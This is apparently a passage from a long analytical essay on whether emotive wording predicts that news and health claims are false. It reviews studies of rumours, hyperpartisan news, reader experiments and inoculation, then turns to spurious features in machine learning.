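Emotional words were a much better guide in a study of Chinese health rumours. Zhao and Fu (2024), in *Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors*, studied 1,500 items from two websites where people submit rumours for checking. Checkers had judged 1,200 false and 300 true. Sentiment words such as "happy" or "terrible" appeared in 76 per cent of the false items and 29 per cent of the true ones.

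Zhao and Fu labelled each item individually and used each rumour's original wording, so neither publisher-level labels nor paraphrasing explains their result. But their sample is unusual, because someone had already doubted every item enough to send it to a fact-checker, and four in five were false. Of the items with sentiment words, 91 per cent were false, but so were 57 per cent of those without.

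The true items also seem to have been a different kind of text from the false ones. First-person pronouns appeared in 59 per cent of the true items and only 5 per cent of the false ones, a gap too large to attribute to honesty. Perhaps many of the true items were announcements or personal accounts, while the rumours were general statements about what cures or causes disease. If so, the sentiment words may partly separate genres rather than true items from false ones.

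Some of the smaller results are closer to those of the cancer study. Extreme adverbs such as "absolutely" and "completely" appeared in 46 per cent of the Chinese rumours and 36 per cent of the true items, a ratio of 1.3, the same as for certainty words among posts on the same therapies. However, posts with a link were less likely to be misinformation in the cancer study, while links were more common in the Chinese rumours (371 of 1,200, or 31 per cent) than in the true items (48 of 300, or 16 per cent).

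### Spotting a partisan site without spotting a false story

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2018) is the most careful older test on news articles. Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, and hyperpartisan news is extremely one-sided news. BuzzFeed journalists had checked everything that nine American publishers posted on Facebook on seven working days in September 2016, shortly before the presidential election. Three publishers were mainstream, three were hyperpartisan on the left and three were hyperpartisan on the right. Potthast and colleagues recovered 1,627 of the articles. They counted an article as fake if the journalists had rated it mostly false or a mixture of true and false, and set aside articles that made no factual claim.

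| Publishers | Articles with factual claims | Fake | Share fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 814 | 8 | 1% |
| Hyperpartisan left | 248 | 66 | 27% |
| Hyperpartisan right | 501 | 225 | 45% |
| All hyperpartisan | 749 | 291 | 39% |

Hyperpartisan publishers produced 291 of the 299 fakes, or 97 per cent, but 61 per cent of their articles were mostly true. The fakes include articles rated as mixtures of true and false. If only articles rated mostly false count as fake, the share of fakes falls to 6 per cent of articles on the left, 14 per cent on the right and none in the mainstream.

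The researchers trained a program on features such as common function words, sequences of letters, readability scores and the number of quotations. They tested it only on publishers it had not seen in training, because a program that seems to detect fake news may only be recognising a particular site's habits. They criticise earlier work for omitting this step.

They report the results as F1 scores, which combine two measures of a detector. Precision is the share of flagged articles that really are of the kind the detector is looking for. Recall is the share of articles of that kind that it flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

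F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In detecting hyperpartisan articles, the program had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.89, for an F1 of 0.78. In detecting fakes among the hyperpartisan articles, it had a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.49, for an F1 of 0.46.

The program's F1 of 0.46 was worse than the 0.56 from simply calling every hyperpartisan article fake, regardless of its text. That rule has a precision of 0.39, the share of the articles that are fake, and a recall of 1. The program flagged 49 per cent of the fake articles and 41 per cent of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A flag therefore raised the chance that a hyperpartisan article was fake from 39 to 43 per cent.

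Here, as in the invented example of the careful and careless publishers, the kind of publisher screened off the style almost completely.

Style can still help a reader who doesn't know the publisher. Suppose the program flags the true and false articles of hyperpartisan sites at the same rate. It would then flag about 262 of the 299 fakes and 714 of the 1,264 true articles, so a fake would be about 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a true article. A flagged article would have a 27 per cent chance of being fake, compared with 19 per cent for all the articles. Knowing that the article came from a hyperpartisan site would raise the chance to 39 per cent, so the publisher is better evidence than the style.

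The researchers also trained a program only on mainstream and right-wing articles, then gave it left-wing ones. It classed 74 per cent of them as right-wing. The two sides wrote alike, but the right-wing sites had a much larger share of fakes. A reader who went by style alone would trust both sides equally, and would miss a difference they could have learned from the site's name.

These figures come from nine publishers in one week of one American campaign, and usually a single journalist rated each article. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2018, although one that scores well on ordinary articles may fail when someone rewrites them in another style. The study's main lesson is that the same program, run on the same articles, succeeded or failed depending on whether the researchers used it to find a kind of publisher or a kind of claim.

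### Labelling the publisher instead of the claim

Checking articles individually is slow, so many studies give every article from a publisher the same label. Carrasco-Farré (2022) did this for 92,112 articles in *The fingerprints of misinformation*. The misinformation came from nearly 200 websites that volunteers had sorted into clickbait, conspiracy theories, fake news, hate, junk science and rumours. The factual news came from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Guardian*. He reports that the misinformation was on average 3 per cent easier to read and 15 per cent less varied in vocabulary, appealed 37 per cent more to morality and relied ten times more on negative sentiment.

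He counts every article from certain sites, including Freedom Daily, as fake news, but BuzzFeed's journalists had rated 48 of Freedom Daily's 94 factual articles mostly true. His analysis therefore treats any stylistic habit of the site's writers as a sign of falsehood, even if it appears just as often in their accurate articles.

In the 2018 results, the program that looked for hyperpartisan style flagged 89 per cent of hyperpartisan articles and 38 per cent of mainstream ones. If every hyperpartisan article counted as fake, the program's likelihood ratio for fakes would appear to be 2.3, but it falls to about 1.6 when the articles are rated individually.

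The labels in Carrasco-Farré's data are also a problem because the volunteers were told to look at tone, including whether a site often used capital letters or hyperbolic words. The definition of clickbait even covers sites whose content is generally credible but whose headlines exaggerate. When a study counts such sites as misinformation, any distinctive style it finds in misinformation is partly a result of its own labelling instructions.

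The size of the difference in sentiment is also easy to misread. The method gives each of 2,477 words a score from −5 to +5 and adds up the scores in each article. Fake news averaged −3.51 and factual news −0.19, which Carrasco-Farré describes as 18 times more negative. But the factual average is so close to zero that a small change in it would change the ratio a lot. The margin of error for that average runs from −0.84 to 0.45, and at −0.84, fake news would be only about 4 times as negative. The gap of 3.3 points is roughly one strongly negative word per article, and the median article had 461 words.

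Two kinds of misinformation site were more positive than the newspapers, with junk science averaging +2.52 and rumours +0.86. This fits Hosseini and Staab's finding that false health claims were happier than true ones. In Carrasco-Farré's model, an article with an extremely negative score had a 1.5 per cent chance of coming from the newspapers, and one with an extremely positive score had a 1.9 per cent chance. A negative tone made an article more likely to come from a hate site and a positive tone made it more likely to come from a junk science site, so neither did much to identify the newspapers.

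Carrasco-Farré defends labelling by publisher, arguing that it works at large scale and captures the intent to mislead better than ratings of single articles do. He acknowledges that the results may reflect features of the particular websites. His defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know which sites set out to deceive, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular story is true, because such sites can print accurate stories that suit their purposes.

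People can also mislead with accurate stories from reputable newspapers. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023) object in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* that sorting sources into reliable and unreliable hides this. Someone who shares a sober, correct newspaper report to support a misleading story about vaccines would count as sharing reliable news under publisher labels, and the report's tone would give readers no warning.

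### From one subject to another

Articles labelled by publisher can still be compared fairly across subjects if the method is the same for each. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) compared 41,172 English-language articles from American and Canadian publishers on the economy, entertainment, health, science and sport. Half came from publishers with high reliability ratings, such as Reuters, and half from publishers with low ones, including satirical sites. Francis scored each article on scales that linguists use to describe kinds of writing.

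The differences between credible and non-credible articles varied by subject. Credible articles told more of a story than non-credible ones in economic news, but slightly less of one in health news. They were more self-contained, like academic writing, on health and entertainment, but less so on science and the economy. Credible and non-credible publishers wrote about sport in almost the same way.

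The largest difference was 0.87 standard deviations, in economic news. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a reader using that scale alone could classify publishers correctly about 67 per cent of the time, given equal numbers of each kind. The largest difference in sport was 0.34, for which accuracy would be 57 per cent. These figures are for recognising publishers, and recognising false articles would presumably be harder.

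Researchers disagree about whether misinformation is simple or complicated. Carrasco-Farré found fake news easier to read than newspapers, but Francis found that non-credible news was generally more abstract and technical. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2025) report the most striking result in that direction. Their paper, *Linguistic patterns in pandemic-related content*, compares 7,588 posts they describe as false narratives about COVID-19 with 10,700 general posts about COVID-19 and 5,787 about monkeypox.

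Sikosana and colleagues estimated that the false narratives took more than 15 years of schooling to understand, compared with 11 for the general posts and 9 for the monkeypox posts. The false narratives had about one exclamation mark per hundred posts, while the general posts had nearly six and the monkeypox posts twelve. But eight alarming words, including "panic" and "crisis", were two and a half times as common in the false narratives as in either of the other groups. The researchers conclude that the false narratives copied the restrained style of experts while adding frightening words. A reader who took exclamation marks as a sign of falsehood would therefore have trusted the false narratives more than the other posts.

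The data may not support that conclusion. The false narratives came from the collection described in *Covid-19 Fake News Infodemic Research Dataset (CoVID19-FNIR Dataset)* (Saenz, Kalathur Gopal and Shukla, 2021), which contains both fake news and true news from publishers' verified Twitter accounts. Unless Sikosana and colleagues used only the fake part, some of their "false narratives" were true. The general posts they used for comparison also include false claims, so they may have compared two mixtures of true and false claims.

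Saenz and colleagues also removed special characters from the text. If these included some exclamation marks, the restrained punctuation is partly their own work. Losing full stops would matter even more, because the usual formula for reading level includes the average length of a sentence:

grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Deleting the full stop between two twelve-word sentences makes one 24-word sentence and raises the grade level by 4.7, which is more than the entire 4.4 gap between the false narratives and the general COVID-19 posts. The cleaning can't have removed all the punctuation, because question marks survived, and the published description doesn't make clear how much of the gap the cleaning explains. Sikosana and colleagues warn that the way each collection was built may also account for some of the differences. The higher rate of alarming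 words is less affected by the cleaning, since removing punctuation doesn't add words such as "panic", but it is based on only eight words.

### From one year to another

Even within a single fact-checker's archive, the link between tone and truth has shifted. Schlicht (2025), in *Analyzing the temporal dynamics of linguistic features contained in misinformation*, scored the sentiment of 23,786 statements that the American site PolitiFact checked between 2010 and 2024, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). In 2010–2014, true and false statements scored about the same, close to zero. In 2015–2019, false statements were more negative. In 2020–2024, the gap narrowed because true statements had become more negative too.

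The gap in tone was never large. Over the whole period, false statements averaged −0.065 and statements of mixed accuracy −0.026, while accurate statements were statistically indistinguishable from the mixed ones. With thousands of statements, even a small difference is statistically significant. But Schlicht's margins of error imply that individual statements differ by 0.3 or more, so a gap of 0.04 is only about a tenth of the ordinary variation and is of little use for judging a single claim.

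Schlicht scored PolitiFact's short summaries of the claims, which he calls a sanitised version of the original, because the originals were often missing or were images. A furious post may therefore have been scored as a journalist's calm sentence, and the real difference in tone could be larger or smaller than the one he measured.

Part of the change over time comes from what PolitiFact chose to check. Social networks and other online sources made up 20 per cent of its leading sources in 2010–2014 and 80 per cent in 2020–2024. Claims from these sources were mostly false and tended to be negative, while claims by individual politicians were closer to neutral and more evenly split between true and false. Negative wording could have become linked to falsehood simply because PolitiFact began to check more viral posts. If so, here too, tone adds much less evidence about a claim's truth once the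 kind of source is known.

Numbers can be a sign of accuracy in one setting and of falsehood in another. Percentages and dates were more typical of PolitiFact's accurate statements. In the cancer posts, numbers were slightly more common in misinformation, and in the Chinese rumours extreme numbers such as 100% and 99.99 appeared in 46 per cent of the false items and 30 per cent of the true ones. People probably used numbers for different purposes, which a general rule about numbers would miss. A politician who gives a percentage may be quoting official statistics, while someone who says that a diet is 100 per cent effective is boasting.

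Around 2017, false political claims sounded slightly gloomier than true ones, but by 2024 a gloomy tone was a less reliable sign that a claim was false.

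## How readers respond to emotive wording, and whether they are right to

Experiments that change a claim's wording but not its content suggest that readers find a claim less believable when it is worded emotively. Many researchers had worried about the opposite effect, that strong feeling makes people gullible by distracting them from asking whether a claim is true. Readers seldom know what share of the emotive claims they see are false, so they may discount these claims too much or too little.

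### One claim, two wordings

Phillips and colleagues used only false claims in their first two experiments. In the first, 1,005 people each saw three claims, either all in emotive wording or all in plain wording. They rated from 1 to 5 how truthful each claim was and how far they agreed with it, and the score was the average of the two ratings. Among people who saw no fact-check, the emotive versions scored 0.33 points lower. In the second experiment, 1,002 people each rated two emotive and two plain claims from a set of ten, and the drop was 0.36.

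The researchers had expected emotive claims to be more believable, and perhaps harder to correct. Fact-checks did lower belief in the emotive versions less than in the plain ones. The drop was 41 per cent smaller in the first experiment and 33 per cent smaller in the second. But readers already doubted the emotive versions before the fact-checks, so there was less belief to remove.

The third experiment included true claims. It reused the answers of 509 people from the control group of an earlier study, who had rated the accuracy of 32 news headlines on a six-point scale. Half the headlines were true, and each person saw half of them in emotive wording. In plain wording, true headlines scored 1.79 points higher than false ones. Emotive wording lowered the scores of false headlines by 0.35 points and of true ones by 0.14, which widened the gap to 2.00 points. This gap measures discernment,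 or how much more a person believes true claims than false ones.

The drop in belief doesn't seem to come from readers being upset. Before the second experiment, other people had rated how the claims made them feel. In five of the ten pairs, the emotive version stirred clearly more negative feeling than the plain one. Belief fell in both sets of five, but the fall was about two thirds smaller in the pairs that differed more in feeling. The researchers write in their discussion that these pairs aroused more scepticism, if anything, but their results show the opposite.

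The effect also varied widely between claims. Across all 45 pairs in the three experiments, emotive wording lowered belief by 0.22 points on average, but the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.27. If those effects follow a bell curve, emotive wording would raise belief in about one claim in five. Some of the variation may come from emotive versions that asserted slightly more than the plain ones. The researchers say they would need more claims to find out which features matter.

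Everyone in these experiments had to judge whether something was true, which people scrolling through a feed may never do. The experiments also tested mostly negative emotion, and their online volunteers don't represent the wider public.

A larger experiment found a drop in agreement that didn't help readers tell true claims from false ones. Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026), in *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, gave 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland eight statements about climate change, four true and four false. Some statements were worded neutrally, and others used one of seven persuasion techniques, including loaded language such as "It is foolish to…". Participants then rated their agreement with the bare claim behind each statement.

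Loaded language lowered agreement with true claims by 0.111 points on a six-point scale and with false claims by about 0.105. Name-calling lowered it more, by 0.35 points for true claims and 0.17 for false ones. Statements with a persuasion technique averaged 65 words and neutral ones 42, which may have affected the ratings. The study measured agreement, while the third experiment by Phillips and colleagues measured perceived accuracy. Both found that emotive wording lowers belief, but only the Phillips experiment found a larger drop for false claims.

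### Emotive corrections on X

Phillips and colleagues also looked for the same reaction outside the laboratory. On X, users can add a "Community Note" to another person's post to correct it or supply missing context, and other users rate whether the note is helpful. The researchers used a program to score the emotional language in 58,358 notes on 33,591 posts.

Raters found notes with more emotive language less helpful. When the score for negative language rose from 7 to 60 per cent, the predicted chance that a rater would find a note helpful fell from 63 to 49 per cent. When the score for positive language rose from 1.5 to 16 per cent, that chance fell from 58 to 54 per cent.

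The posts themselves showed the reverse pattern. After adjusting for factors such as the poster's follower count, the most negative posts had about 14,100 predicted likes and 3,000 predicted retweets, compared with 12,200 and 2,300 for the least negative. People may therefore share emotive posts that they would doubt if asked about them.

This evidence is weaker than the experiments because the emotive notes weren't paired with calm notes making the same point, and people who write angry notes may also write notes that are worse in other ways. Helpfulness ratings also don't measure accuracy, since a rater may think a sarcastic note is correct but unlikely to persuade anyone.

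### Feeling upset and reading upset prose

Other studies have linked emotion to greater belief in false news. Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, asked 409 people how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions, then had them rate 20 headlines. People who felt almost any emotion more strongly, pleasant or unpleasant, believed false headlines more, but not true ones. The exceptions were states such as "attentive" and "interested", which are closer to concentration than to feeling.

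In four experiments with 3,884 people in all, some participants were told to judge headlines by emotion and others by reason. On a six-point accuracy scale, people rated false headlines 1.20 points above the minimum in the control group and 1.32 when told to rely on emotion. Ratings of true headlines were about the same in every group, and the instruction to use reason made no difference. The effect of relying on emotion did not appear in the fourth experiment, which recruited people through a different company and in which fewer of them followed the instructions.

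Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, showed 998 people 16 headlines each and asked them to pick emoticons for what they felt on reading each one. Compared with when they felt nothing, people who felt an emotion had about three times the odds of believing a true headline and four times the odds of believing a false one. They were therefore worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they felt something. The exception was anger, which went with better discernment when the headline went against the reader's politics.

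People reported an emotion for 69.9 per cent of false headlines and 68.7 per cent of true ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. So feeling an emotion about a headline is almost no evidence about whether it is true.

These results are compatible with an effect of emotive wording but don't isolate it, because a calm headline such as "Inspectors find lead in the water at three primary schools" can still alarm parents. Bago and colleagues compared different headlines, which differed in content as well as wording, and Martel and colleagues compared people in different moods or with different instructions.

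Both effects can also influence belief in the same headline. Suppose emotive wording raises the share of readers who are upset from 60 to 70 per cent, and being upset adds half a point to belief. That raises average belief by only 0.05 points. If the same wording also makes readers suspicious, and this lowers belief by 0.40 points, belief still falls by 0.35. This would also explain why the drop was smaller for pairs of claims that differed more in the feeling they stirred, although ten pairs are too few to be confident.

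Belief may also cause the feeling. Someone who believes a story about poisoned water has more reason to be afraid than someone who thinks it is a hoax. Feeling and belief would then occur together even if feeling had no influence on judgement.

Bago and colleagues tested whether people would judge headlines better if they controlled their emotions. Asking people not to let their feelings show seemed to help slightly in one experiment, but not in two further experiments with about 3,000 people each. The researchers found no effect when they combined all three experiments, which included 6,702 people. They didn't check whether participants felt less emotion, so the result is only weak evidence against the idea that feelings mislead people.

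### Discernment and overall scepticism

A reader can become more sceptical without becoming better at telling true claims from false ones. A 2025 review by Pfänder and Altay, *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, measures this ability, called discernment, separately from scepticism bias, which is how far ratings of true news fall short of the ideal, minus how far ratings of false news exceed it.

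In one example, people in study A accept 50 per cent of true news and 20 per cent of false news, while people in study B accept 80 per cent of true news and 50 per cent of false news. Discernment, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 30 points in both studies. Scepticism bias is the percentage of true news wrongly rejected minus the percentage of false news wrongly accepted, which is +30 points in study A (50 − 20) and −30 points in study B (20 − 50).

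Pfänder and Altay combined 303 results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. People were good at telling true from false, with an average gap of 1.12 standard deviations between their ratings of true and false news. They also erred slightly towards doubt, with a scepticism bias of 0.32 standard deviations. When the news went against their politics, they were 0.78 standard deviations more sceptical but no worse at telling true from false.

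These figures depend on how researchers choose the headlines. Most of the studies took false headlines from fact-checking websites. Three papers used headlines gathered automatically as they were published, and their participants were worse at telling true from false and erred towards believing headlines. False stories that a fact-checker has picked out may be easier to spot than ordinary ones.

By these definitions, emotive wording in the third experiment by Phillips and colleagues increased discernment by 0.21 points and the scepticism bias by 0.49. In the climate experiment, loaded language left discernment almost unchanged and increased the bias by about 0.22.

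Even the gain in discernment may be partly a side effect of scepticism. Signal detection theory separates a reader's ability from their bias. It assumes that each headline seems true to some degree, and that the reader calls it true if that degree passes a threshold. Ability is how much truer the true headlines seem than the false ones, and bias is how high the threshold is.

Suppose a reader calls 95 per cent of true headlines and 50 per cent of false ones true, and that how true the headlines seem follows a bell curve of the same width for each group. If the reader raises the threshold for calling a headline true by 0.6 standard deviations, these figures fall to about 85 and 27 per cent. The gap grows from 45 to 58 points, although the reader is no better at telling true headlines from false ones. It grows because most true headlines were far enough above the old threshold to pass the new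 one too. Emotive wording may have made readers stricter in this way in the third experiment, and a difference between average ratings isn't enough to rule that out.

### Is the scepticism justified?

Phillips and colleagues conclude that emotional language "induces justified skepticism". Nothing in their third experiment could justify that skepticism, because every headline, true or false, appeared both with and without emotive wording, so the wording was no evidence of whether a headline was true (a likelihood ratio of 1). Participants were already suspicious of emotive wording, and whether that suspicion serves them well depends on the headlines they see elsewhere.

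The half of the headlines that were true also matters. The drops of 0.35 and 0.14 points show what would happen with other mixtures. If a share *p* of emotive headlines is true, the average rating moves towards the truth by

(1 − *p*) × 0.35 − *p* × 0.14

This is positive only if *p* is below 0.35 ÷ 0.49, or about 71 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to loaded language in the climate experiment, where the drops were 0.105 for false claims and 0.111 for true ones. A plus sign means ratings move closer to the truth.

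| Emotive claims that are true | Change, using the drops in Phillips and colleagues | Change, using the drops in Bruns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| 61% | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| 71% | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 99.5% | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The calculation assumes that the drops stay the same whatever the mixture, and that a point of misplaced doubt is exactly as bad as a point of misplaced belief. The drops are also estimates, and the margin of error on the drop for true headlines alone means the threshold could be between about 64 and 81 per cent. With the climate figures, the threshold is about 49 per cent.

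Most people's news is well above these thresholds. Martel and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news makes up less than half a per cent of Americans' daily media diet, though some groups, including social media users over 65, see far more. Emotive headlines are probably false more often than that. But if half a per cent of all headlines were false, 29 per cent of emotive headlines would be false only if emotive wording were about 80 times as common in false headlines as in true ones. In studies of news and posts, the ratios for tone were mostly between 1 and 4.

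The estimate counts only fake news, and ordinary newspapers also print misleading headlines. Even so, with a likelihood ratio of 3, about 12 per cent of all headlines would have to be false for readers to gain from the discount in the first column of the table. Someone who gets most of their news from hyperpartisan pages would gain from it, since 39 per cent of the hyperpartisan articles that BuzzFeed's journalists checked in 2016 were false or partly false (the second row).

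The threshold also changes if one error is worse than the other. If believing a false cancer cure is five times as bad as doubting a true one, discounting emotive headlines is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 93 per cent of them are true. If doubting a true flood warning is five times as bad as believing a false one, the threshold is 33 per cent.

A deeper problem with using average ratings to judge readers' reasoning is that they can count a correct adjustment as a mistake. Suppose a reader thinks a headline is 95 per cent likely to be true, notices that it is emotive, and correctly lowers this to 90. Nine times out of ten the headline will be true and the reader will have moved away from the truth, so the sum above counts the change as a loss, even though the reader now has the right degree of confidence. Squared error, which rewards well-judged confidence, would count the change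 as an improvement on average.

A fairer test of readers' reasoning is whether the size of their discount matches the strength of the evidence. If the six-point scale represents probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent, the drops of 0.14 and 0.35 are about 3 and 7 percentage points. A likelihood ratio of between 1.1 and 1.3 would produce drops of that size for a headline that otherwise seemed 60 per cent likely to be true. Certainty words had a likelihood ratio of 1.3 among posts about the same cancer therapies, and sentiment words had one of 2.6 among Chinese health rumours.

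By this rough standard, readers discount emotive wording by a reasonable amount when they know nothing about the source. The discount is too large when they know the source is reliable, or when its emotive stories are as accurate as its others. Most readers would therefore make more accurate judgements if they also believed true news more. Pfänder and Altay similarly argue that, for news in general, there may be more room to improve discernment by increasing belief in true news than by reducing belief in false news.

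### Teaching people to distrust emotive language

Several campaigns use psychological inoculation to make readers more suspicious of emotive wording. They show people weak examples of a manipulative technique so that people will recognise and resist it later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos, one of them about emotionally manipulative language (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people and a field study of 22,632 YouTube users, the videos made people better at recognising the techniques. People also became better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content and at deciding what to share.

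These experiments tested whether participants could tell invented posts that used a technique from neutral ones, not whether they could tell false posts from true ones. Someone who rejected every emotive post would have done well on the posts about emotional language, but would also reject a frightened person's true account of a bus crash.

*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested the same video about emotional language in conditions closer to ordinary social media use. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed and watched either this video or an unrelated one partway through. The video made people share fewer emotionally manipulative posts when the feed consisted entirely of invented posts made to test that technique, but not when it contained real posts or also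 included invented posts using other techniques. Four of the five researchers also worked on the experiments with paired headlines.

The sharpest criticism concerns games that work on the same principle. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used signal detection theory to reanalyse earlier studies of two games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. When the true and false items were comparable, the games didn't help players tell them apart, but made them more likely to call any item false.

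Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), who support the games, accepted in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that the games might also affect how people judge real news. They tested exercises that tell players whether they were right, and reported that the exercises improved discernment.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) disputed the finding in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. Across 33 experiments with 37,025 people, they found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from real information. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that the critics had reanalysed only 8 studies, and quotes the new team's conclusion that inoculation works "without inducing response bias". An earlier review of 42 studies, *Psychological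 Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, also found that inoculation made people rate misinformation as less credible, by 0.36 standard deviations, and real information as more credible, by 0.20. It didn't reduce their willingness to share misinformation.

The larger reanalysis is the better evidence on whether inoculation makes people more suspicious of everything, although two of its five researchers helped make the videos. It doesn't settle how inoculation affects people's judgment of true claims in emotive wording. People can do well on tests of separating credible news from manipulative posts and still wrongly dismiss credible reports with emotive wording, because the tests may include few or no such reports.

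Phillips and colleagues doubt that people need to be more suspicious of emotive language. They cite research in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when it came with a reminder to think about accuracy, and they warn that inoculation alone could spread distrust of true news. If training doubled the discount that readers already apply to emotive headlines, the ratings of someone who saw emotive headlines that were 90 per cent true would be, on average, nearly 0.2 points further from the truth than if they ignored the wording.

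## What makes a predictive feature spurious

Someone who has learned in one feed to distrust emotive headlines may carry the habit into another feed where it does harm. Computer programs that learn from labelled examples can make the same mistake, because they use whatever features correlate with the right label in those examples, and nothing in the examples shows which features will still work elsewhere.

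Statisticians call a correlation between two things spurious when neither causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the moonlight, but someone could still predict tides fairly well from moonlight. Machine learning researchers borrowed the word "spurious" for a different problem, where a feature predicts the answer well in the data at hand but is still wrong to rely on. They also call such features shortcuts.

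### Stars, moons and hospital tokens

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In its simplest example, a neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network sorted new pictures correctly when they followed this pattern but did no better than guessing when they didn't, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

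Developers usually test a program on a random portion of their data that they held back from training. This test could not have exposed the mistake, because the held-back pictures follow the same pattern. A rule based on shape would have passed, but so would one based on position or on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Collecting more pictures of the same kind would not have helped either.

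A medical case is closer to the example of the careful and careless publishers. A program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others. The token was evidence of pneumonia only because it showed where the scan came from, just as loaded wording was evidence of falsehood only because it showed who had published the claim.

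Researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). Four of the definitions they use differ on whether tone counts as a shortcut.

### If the source of the data changes

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, call a feature stable if, in every setting,

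P(label | feature, setting) = P(label | feature)

and unstable, or spurious, if the probability depends on the setting. For claims, the label is "true" or "false", and a setting might be a website, a subject or a year. Tone is often unstable by this definition. Fearful wording was more common in false claims about the Syrian war, for example, but slightly more common in true claims about politics.

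The formula also counts some cues as unstable even though they are equally strong everywhere, because the probability depends on the base rate as well as on the cue. A reader who knows the new base rate can correct for this with Bayes' rule. A change in the likelihood ratio itself is more dangerous, because the reader would have to count the cue again to notice it.

### If only the wording changes

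Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider what happens when someone alters one aspect of a text and leaves the rest alone. Let Z be an aspect that should not affect the prediction, such as tone, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z. A program *f* is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

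for every pair of values z and z′. A detector that was invariant to tone would give "Council raises bus fares by 10 per cent" and "Shameless council slaps shock 10 per cent on your bus fares!" the same probability of being false.

A feature can be evidence that a claim is true without affecting whether it is true. Cooling a thermometer does not lower a patient's temperature, but doctors are still right to read thermometers. Similarly, rewriting a headline about fares does not change the fares, and the same holds for any rewriting that keeps the claim. If every feature that can be changed without changing the facts were spurious, tone would always be a spurious guide to truth, even in a feed where loaded claims are false far more often than neutral ones.

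Veitch and colleagues accept part of this. They let the analyst decide which dependences are spurious for a given purpose, and they prove that an invariant program may discard information that is useful in every setting.

Their experiments also show why someone might accept that loss. They trained models to predict, from the text of Amazon reviews, whether readers had found a review helpful. They arranged the training data so that 30 per cent of favourable reviews and 70 per cent of unfavourable ones counted as helpful. An ordinary model learned to use this pattern, so its accuracy fell as the researchers reversed the pattern in the test data, and it was worse than chance when 80 per cent of favourable reviews were helpful. Models trained to depend less on whether a review was favourable were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, but their accuracy fell much less when the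 pattern changed.

### Irrelevant words and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) point out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that programs also misuse words that are necessary for a correct prediction. They distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that a text with the feature and a certain label would lose the label if someone changed the feature. The second is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

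"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" (Joshi et al., 2022) defines the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. The paper acknowledges that, taken strictly, this definition makes almost every word somewhat spurious, because context can change any word's effect. It therefore uses necessity to separate two kinds of spurious feature. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant, since changing it does not affect whether the review is favourable. The word "not" is necessary but not sufficient. Deleting it from "the film is not good" reverses the verdict, but a program also needs the rest of the sentence to predict that verdict.

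Adding or removing "shameless" does not change whether a report of a fare rise is true, so the word is an irrelevant feature for detecting false claims. But "slaughtered" asserts scale and intent, so replacing it with "killed", or the reverse, can change whether a claim is true. A detector that ignored every loaded word would therefore miss some of what makes claims false.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar drawback in experiments where a model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To create an irrelevant feature, they added two exclamation marks to a quarter of the examples, 90 per cent of which had the label "neither". Existing methods for removing a bias worked for the exclamation marks. But erasing a necessary feature such as negation from the model's internal representation significantly hurt performance.

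### If no single word should be informative

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the idea that understanding a sentence means combining its words. In a fair test of understanding, they argue, no word should be informative by itself. With two equally common labels, that means

P(label | word) = 0.5

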